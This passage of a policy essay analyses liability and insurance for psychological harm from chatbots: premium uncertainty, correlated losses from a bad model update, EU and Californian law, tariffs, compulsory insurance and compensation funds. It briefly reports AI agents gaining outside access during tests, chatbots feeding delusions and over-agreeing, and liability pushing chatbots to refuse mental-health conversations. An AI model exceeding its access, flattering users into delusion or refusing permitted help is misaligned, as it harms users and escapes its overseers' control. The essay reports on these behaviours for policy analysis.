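The highest figure is about 2,000 times the lowest, and none of the assumptions is absurd. A payout of $5 million is less than Kaley's award, and $50,000 is within the range that English judges use for moderately severe psychiatric illness. The possible claim rates are at least as far apart, because nobody knows how many people who show signs of psychosis while using a chatbot are ill because of it.

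For a company whose users each pay $20 a month, a premium of $1.40 per user per year would be trivial, but $104 would take more than two-fifths of its revenue. A company with mostly free users could not afford the higher premium. An insurer that cannot tell which price is right has an obvious reason to exclude the risk with CG 40 47 rather than cover it.

The calculation also leaves out claims that fail. If only one claim in five is valid, the insurer defends ten claims a year and pays two. Its cost rises to $3 million, of which $2 million is for lawyers. Clearer rules on causation could therefore lower the premium without changing what any victim receives.

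The cost of claims will also vary from year to year. If claims arrive independently at an average of two a year, about one year in seven will have none and about one in nineteen will have five or more. Even if every claim costs exactly $700,000, the standard deviation of the annual cost is about $990,000, or 71 percent of the $1.4 million average. Insurers normally manage this variation by selling many policies.

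### Why more policies may not help

Suppose an insurer sells N such policies. The annual loss on each has the same standard deviation, σ, and each pair of policies has the same correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, a bad year for one company tells the insurer nothing about the others. If ρ is 1, they all have bad years together. The variance of the total loss is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy:

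standard deviation of the average = σ√((1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N)

When ρ is 0, this becomes σ/√N, which shrinks towards zero as the insurer sells more policies. When ρ is above 0, it never falls below σ√ρ. The table rounds σ to $1 million.

| Policies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | $316,000 | $436,000 | $608,000 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $330,000 | $554,000 |
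| 10,000 | $10,000 | $316,000 | $548,000 |

If losses on different policies have a correlation of only 0.1, going from 100 policies to 10,000 hardly reduces the risk per policy. The standard deviation of the total loss on 10,000 policies would be about $3.2 billion, compared with $100 million if the losses were independent. The insurer has to hold capital against that risk and charge its customers for it.

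A correlation can also fail to show up in past claims. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies that all build on the same model and have 1 million users each. In an ordinary year, each company averages two claims, independently of the others. Once every 50 years on average, a bad update raises this to 50 claims per company.

| | Ordinary year | Year with a bad update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average claims per company | 2 | 50 |
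| Total claims | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost at $700,000 each | $700 million | $17.5 billion |

Over the long run, the correlation between any two of these policies is about 0.94. But there is an 87 percent chance that seven years of claims will include no bad update. An actuary using those claims would then see policies that look independent, and the insurer would charge about $1.4 million for each before expenses. The right premium is about $2.1 million, and even that doesn't raise the money in time, because one bad year costs as much as 17 years of premiums at that rate.

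Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has made the same point about the AI market. Leung and colleagues cite his view that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss by one customer but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that hits many customers at once. They consider this the only really new insurability problem in their study, and found no product that covered it across all of an insurer's customers.

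An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays under each policy. With a limit of $5 million a year, including defence costs, the bad update would cost it at most $2.5 billion instead of $17.5 billion. But each company would owe $35 million on average and have only $5 million of cover, so many victims might collect little.

An insurer could also cover companies that use different models. If it divided its customers equally among four models whose failures were unrelated, the minimum standard deviation would fall by half, from σ√ρ to σ√(ρ/4). But only a few developers make the most advanced models, and they may make similar mistakes. If they all train their chatbots on what users like, the chatbots could all agree with users too readily.

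Insurers could share the largest losses in a common pool, or sell some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Leung and colleagues explain that such a bond needs an agreed trigger and that AI does not have one. An earthquake's magnitude is known within minutes, but it could take years of lawsuits to find out how many people a bad AI update had made ill.

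## New liability rules and proposals for AI

People in the European Union will be able to claim compensation when a defective AI product makes them mentally ill, without proving that its maker was careless. The rules apply to products released from 9 December 2026. California has a narrower law that provides a fixed payment to users injured when a companion chatbot breaks certain safety rules. Some scholars want to go further and require AI companies to buy insurance, partly in the hope that insurers will make them more careful.

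### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It defines software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Software already on the market stays under the old rules unless the company modifies it substantially, for example with an update that creates a danger the original risk assessment did not cover.

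Any individual who suffers a covered injury can claim, whether or not they used the product, but businesses cannot. Covered injuries include "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, a claimant needs a medically certified condition that affects their general health and could require treatment. If Daniel lived in the EU, his psychosis would qualify.

He would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect made him ill. A warning label can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Several rules also help him with the evidence:

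- If his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
- If he proves a defect that typically causes his kind of illness, the court presumes that it caused his.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

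The company can try to rebut each presumption. The last rule should help claimants who cannot explain how a model works, but it helps less when it is uncertain what would have happened without the chatbot. In the earlier example, where 100 of the 120 patients would have developed psychosis anyway, the chatbot is not a likely cause of any one patient's illness.

The directive forbids any cap on a company's financial liability, so EU countries cannot copy the American damages caps. But national law still determines how to calculate compensation and whether it covers pain and suffering. Daniel could recover his lost wages in any EU country, but any payment for his suffering would depend on where he sued. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that draft national laws already differ on this.

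Many countries were also behind schedule. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had passed the necessary laws by late summer, twelve that had drafts and five with no known progress. A directive does not by itself give people claims against private companies, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait until it passes its law.

The directive will give insurers some useful information, because it requires countries to publish final appeal court judgments, which the European Commission will collect in a public database. But the database will not include settlements or most trial judgments, which are how claims usually end.

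### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not count distress without a recognised illness as damage. Nor does it count privacy violations or discrimination, unless they lead to an injury it covers. Anna could claim if the picture caused a diagnosed illness and she could show that the app was defective, but not for the humiliation alone. Maria's injury is to her reputation, so the directive does not cover it.

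She would face another obstacle, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view of the old rules in 2021, in the case of a reader who sued a newspaper over a column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot company could cite that ruling against Daniel by comparing its chatbot's replies to the column. He would answer that his complaint is about the software that kept producing the replies, much as Garcia sued over the design of an app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The court has not yet decided the question, but his answer seems better, because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems while excluding most of what a chatbot does.

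People with dignitary injuries can still sue under other laws, such as the GDPR or national rules on defamation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some for discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the proposed AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes. The new directive already covers AI that injures someone as a charger might, which weakens the comparison.

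The larger gaps concern dignitary harm and accidents during pre-market testing. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) links renewed calls for liability rules to incidents in which AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations during tests. The AI Act allows fines for some such conduct, but a fine does not compensate the person harmed.

### California's chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for customer service. A company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. A company that knows a user is a minor must also remind them every three hours to take a break.

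Someone injured by a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Unlike the workers who sued under the Illinois fingerprint law, they have to show an injury beyond the violation itself.

The law does not define how to count violations. Suppose a company never built the reminder, and a 15-year-old talks to its chatbot for six hours without a break on each of 50 days. She should have received two reminders a day, so a court could count 100 violations and award $100,000, or it could treat the missing feature as one violation and award $1,000. Either way, she would have to show that the missing reminders injured her.

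Daniel would probably get nothing under this law. He is an adult, he knew he was talking to a machine, and none of the duties concerns delusions. A company's liability depends on which rules it breaks, so a company that follows all of them owes nothing under the law even if its chatbot makes people ill. Daniel could still sue for negligence, because the law leaves other claims intact.

Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws similar to California's in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) finds that Oregon defines a companion chatbot more narrowly than California and Washington do. The three laws also differ in their remedies.

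| State | What an injured user can claim |
| --- | --- |
| California | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon | Actual damages or statutory damages of $1,000 |
| Washington | Actual damages, which a judge can increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 limit |

The Oregon entry comes from the law firm Miller Nash, which notes that only private lawsuits can enforce that state's law. The Washington entry comes from an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Washington's remedy may be of little use to someone who is ill, because it relies on the state's consumer protection statute, which the courts have read as compensating injuries to business or property, not personal injury or mental distress.

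In September 2026 California enacted a law named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act could be liable. The duty to alert gives a jury a definite standard to apply, which the Raines' negligence claim lacks.

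Another California law, AB 316, bars a company from defending itself simply by saying that its AI acted autonomously, as Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI*. The company can still dispute causation. It may want to tell its insurer that nobody chose the chatbot's reply, because that makes the injury look more like an accident.

### A tariff for mental harm

These laws leave juries or national courts to decide how much to award for a serious illness. Four proposals would change how much companies pay or who pays.

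| Proposal | What raises a company's bill | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Could an insurer price it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tariff | More proven illnesses | Victims if the sums are too low, users if they are too high | The size of claims, but not their number |
| Punitive multiplier | More claims, or a higher estimate of unpaid harm | The company and its users if the estimate is too high | Hardly, and some states forbid cover |
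| Compulsory insurance | A higher premium, if the insurer can spot careless companies | The insurer at first, then its customers | It would have to |
| Fund paid for by a levy | Usually more users or revenue | All the companies that pay the levy | It could adjust the levy afterwards |

Nobody seems to have worked out a tariff for mental harm from AI. The nearest models are the English scales and the graded awards that Bovbjerg, Sloan and Blumstein proposed for American injuries. A legislature could set, say, $10,000 for an illness that clears up within three months, $60,000 for one that lasts a year and $300,000 for one that is permanent, with lost wages added to each.

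A tariff would make an insurer's job easier. In the premium calculation for a chatbot with a million users, the highest estimate was about 2,000 times the lowest. If payouts under a tariff averaged $100,000 and each claim still cost $200,000 to defend, the yearly cost would range from $60,000 for one claim every five years to $6 million for 20 claims a year. The range would still be hundredfold because a tariff doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how many people the chatbot makes ill.

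The strongest objection to the tariff is that companies expecting to pay under it would lobby for low figures, while future victims would not lobby for higher ones because they do not yet know who they are. Britain has already cut whiplash payments to reduce insurance premiums. Low figures would also weaken deterrence for every illness the tariff covers, whereas a low jury award affects only one case.

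A supporter of a damages tariff could reply that a high award is worth little if the company can't pay it. In the hypothetical bankruptcy of Character.AI, where creditors recover 8.6 cents on the dollar, a victim awarded $1 million receives $86,000. The victim would do better with $100,000 from an insurer that was willing to sell cover because it knew how much each claim would cost. This is a good argument for applying a tariff to small companies, but a weak one for limiting what Meta or Google pays.

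### Punitive damages for harm that goes unpaid

Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier charges a company for victims who never sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use punitive damages for disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. Weil and colleagues suggest that insurers might eventually cover liability for "near misses," in which the harm was small but could have been enormous.

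Suppose a company worth $500 million rushes out an update with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $3 billion in harm. The company could not pay $2.5 billion of that, so victims face an expected uncompensated loss of $25 million. The disaster does not happen, but the same carelessness makes ten users ill, about as many as could have been predicted. A court could add $2.5 million to each of their awards so that the company pays for the whole risk while it still has the money.

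A court would have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen, which is difficult. If it put the chance at 1 in 100 when the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the company would pay ten times too much. A jury looking at ten sick people might easily overestimate the danger, and a company that expected this might avoid useful products as well as reckless ones.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times compensatory damages. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), it held that a jury cannot use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and a multiplier for silent victims like Maria comes close to doing that.

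Lawmakers could partly avoid the problem with penalties collected by the state, as in New Mexico's case against Meta. The victim would not receive a windfall, and the state could count people who never sued. Insurance would be harder to include because California does not let insurers pay punitive damages. Cover for near misses would require changing that rule or using a different kind of award.

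### Compulsory insurance

Weil and colleagues also recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, together with strict liability for some of the harm it causes. They compare the insurance requirement to car insurance, which most American drivers must have so that their victims can collect compensation. A legislature could require a chatbot company to carry a set amount of coverage before it releases a new model.

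The main benefit of insurance would come from companies that could not otherwise pay. In the earlier example, a company worth $500 million weighed a possible $3 billion disaster at only $5 per user, so it would not buy a $10 safeguard. Insurance for the full amount would cost at least $30 per user. If the insurer cut most of that premium in return for the safeguard, the company would install it.

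There is some evidence from the oil and gas industry that mandatory insurance reduces harm. The economist Judson Boomhower studied Texas producers after the state required them to insure against environmental damage. Some small producers with poor records left the business, and environmental outcomes improved, partly because of those exits. An AI insurance mandate might also drive out companies with poor records, but it could drive out safe small companies that cannot afford the premium.

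Requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance would effectively ban their products if no insurer would sell the coverage. Insurers already have good reasons to exclude psychological harm from chatbots, and a mandate wouldn't give them data on how often it happens. Insurers might instead sell cheap policies with so many exclusions that a company could comply with the law while its victims got nothing.

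One answer is to let companies prove that they can pay without buying insurance, for example by holding a minimum amount of assets. Trout cites theoretical work suggesting that an asset requirement may be better when a company mostly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mostly controls how bad the accident will be. A chatbot developer controls both, since it can test an update before release and withdraw it quickly afterwards.

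Catastrophe bonds are another answer. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that AI developers sell these bonds to investors. Regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence. Reti and Weil estimate an expected loss of 2 percent a year, with investors wanting an extra four to six times that for the uncertainty:

yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money at stake

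If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, they could raise about $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most a sixth of the $3 billion in the example above. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to several billion dollars, but they designed the bonds for disasters such as an attack on the power grid. Their safety index, which would set each developer's price, would draw on tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests would provide little evidence of whether a chatbot encourages paranoia.

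### Whether insurers make companies safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance often expect insurers to act as private regulators. Trout gives the most detailed account of when this should work for advanced AI, starting with the reasons a company might be too careless. The company might be unable to pay for a disaster, or be racing competitors for customers. Its founders might be overconfident or expect a government rescue. It might also spend too little on safety research because the work is expensive and rivals can copy the results. If none of these problems exists, an insurer has little to correct and may only make the company less careful.

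The insurer then has to do something about the problem. Besides adjusting its prices or refusing cover, it can inspect the company or pay for safety research itself. American car insurers fund an institute that crashes cars and publishes ratings, which no individual driver would have paid for. Trout expects insurers to do most good under these conditions:

- The possible loss is very large and rare, and mostly falls on people who are not customers.
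- One specialised insurer covers the few leading developers, ideally as a mutual, which its customers own.
- Developers cannot meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that belongs to the company it covers.
- The law makes one party liable regardless of fault, which leaves less to argue about.

A single insurer could keep the benefit of its own safety research, and a careless developer could not switch to a more lenient competitor. In a mutual, developers would also pay for each other's disasters, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Trout doubts that such an insurer would appear without government action. Trout works for AIUC, which insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

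Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical of insurers in general. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that insurers often lack either the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence includes cases of insurers failing to work together, charging too little to win business, and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information.

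The last problem is serious for chatbots. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that after a cyberattack, lawyers who direct the investigation often discourage written reports, because people suing the company might obtain them. An insurer could likewise lower its costs by advising a chatbot company not to study whether its users become ill. This would lower the premium without reducing the number of people hurt.

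Trout's narrow mandate resolves some of these doubts, since a monopoly has no reason to undercharge to win customers. Strict liability could also make hiding evidence less useful, because the company would owe damages even if it had been careful. But the company could still dispute whether its chatbot caused the illness, which is usually the main argument in these cases.

The sceptics have the better case on ordinary psychological harm. Most of the victims are users, the losses are small by an insurer's standards, and an insurer has reason to prevent only the harm it expects to pay for. If Maria never found out about the falsehood, the insurer would save nothing by preventing it.

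For a bad update, by contrast, an insurer could require a precaution that is easy to check. The update in the earlier example made 1 in 100 of its million users ill and did $3 billion of harm. If an insurer had made the company try it on 10,000 users first, about 100 would have become ill and the harm would have been about $30 million. But the trial has to last long enough for symptoms to appear. Daniel became ill after two months, so a two-week trial might have missed the problem.

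Even if insurers make products safer, strict liability would duplicate many victims' health insurance, as Geistfeld objects. Suppose it adds $2 million a year in payments for treatment that health insurers would have covered, and lawyers and liability insurers cost another $1 million. Users then pay $3 million more through higher prices. Even if they get the full $2 million back through payments or lower health premiums, strict liability has to prevent more than $1 million of harm a year to be worthwhile.

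The EU directive reduces the duplication by letting an insurer that has taken over a victim's rights seek compensation from the company. This stops two insurers from paying for the same treatment, but it adds the cost of moving the money between them. Strict liability might also make each claim cheaper, since nobody has to prove carelessness. It is unclear which effect is larger, so Geistfeld's argument is a good reason to limit strict liability for medical bills until someone measures them.

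### A compensation fund

A fund could pay victims without a lawsuit. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a compensation fund for damage caused by robots, alongside compulsory insurance. The new directive lets countries use compensation funds, "preferably not funded by public revenue", when no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent, but it does not require countries to create them.

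The United States has run a fund like this for vaccine injuries since 1988. It is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents. An official table lists injuries that are presumed to be caused by a vaccine if they appear within a certain time. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000.

A compensation fund for chatbot harm could pay each patient in proportion to the chance that the chatbot caused the illness, which American courts seldom do. The fund would need research on how many illnesses chatbots cause, but nobody has done that research.

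The main drawback of a flat levy is that it charges careful companies for harm that careless ones cause. Suppose two companies have 10 million users each. One causes 10 illnesses a year and the other 40, and the fund pays $100,000 for each illness. The levy comes to 25 cents per user, or $2.5 million per company. If the careless company prevents 20 of its 40 illnesses, the fund saves $2 million, but half of the saving goes to its competitor. The levy therefore gives the careless company no reason to spend more than $1 million to prevent $2 million of harm. With ten companies of equal size, it would keep only a tenth of the saving.

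Reti and Weil see the same weakness in bonds that pay out according to industry-wide losses, and they propose charging each developer according to its safety record. A fund could do the same, or it could recover its payments by suing companies that had been clearly careless. Either approach would bring back some of the disputes that a fund is supposed to avoid. A flat levy therefore makes most sense as a backup for victims of bankrupt companies, which can no longer be deterred.

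### Whether companies would stop helping

Heavy liability could also lead companies to withdraw useful services. Suppose 100,000 users each value being able to talk to a chatbot about depression at $50, or $5 million in total, and these conversations make ten other people ill, causing $3 million in harm. Users gain $2 million overall. But if the company earns only $1 million from these conversations and has to pay $3 million in damages, it will program the chatbot to refuse them.

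If companies made general chatbots refuse to discuss mental health, users could lose a source of help. Courts are likely to miss this loss because people who got better do not appear as witnesses. The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, suggests that the benefits can be real, but it did not test general chatbots, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Legal pressure can lead companies to remove features. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after lawsuits and criticism from regulators. The decision may have been sensible, since families were suing over those conversations, but some teenagers probably lost a source of comfort. OpenAI, by contrast, supported California's 2026 chatbot law and said the law preserves access to useful tools, but a company's public support for a law is weak evidence of how it will behave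 once people bring claims.

The law's requirement to alert parents could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a company can be sued for missing a warning sign but not for a false alarm, it will send too many alerts. Some teenagers will then stop telling the chatbot how they feel, including a few who are unhappy because of their parents.

The danger is greatest when a company has to pay for illnesses it didn't cause, or when a damages multiplier makes one mistake ruinous. It is smaller when the claimant has to prove a defect, because a chatbot that responds carefully to a depressed person isn't defective just because that person gets worse. Lawmakers could reduce the danger further by exempting companies from punitive damages if their chatbots pass independent tests of how they respond to users in distress. Victims could still claim for their losses. The tests would have to include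 long conversations like Daniel's, because a chatbot can answer a single worrying message well and still feed a delusion over two months.
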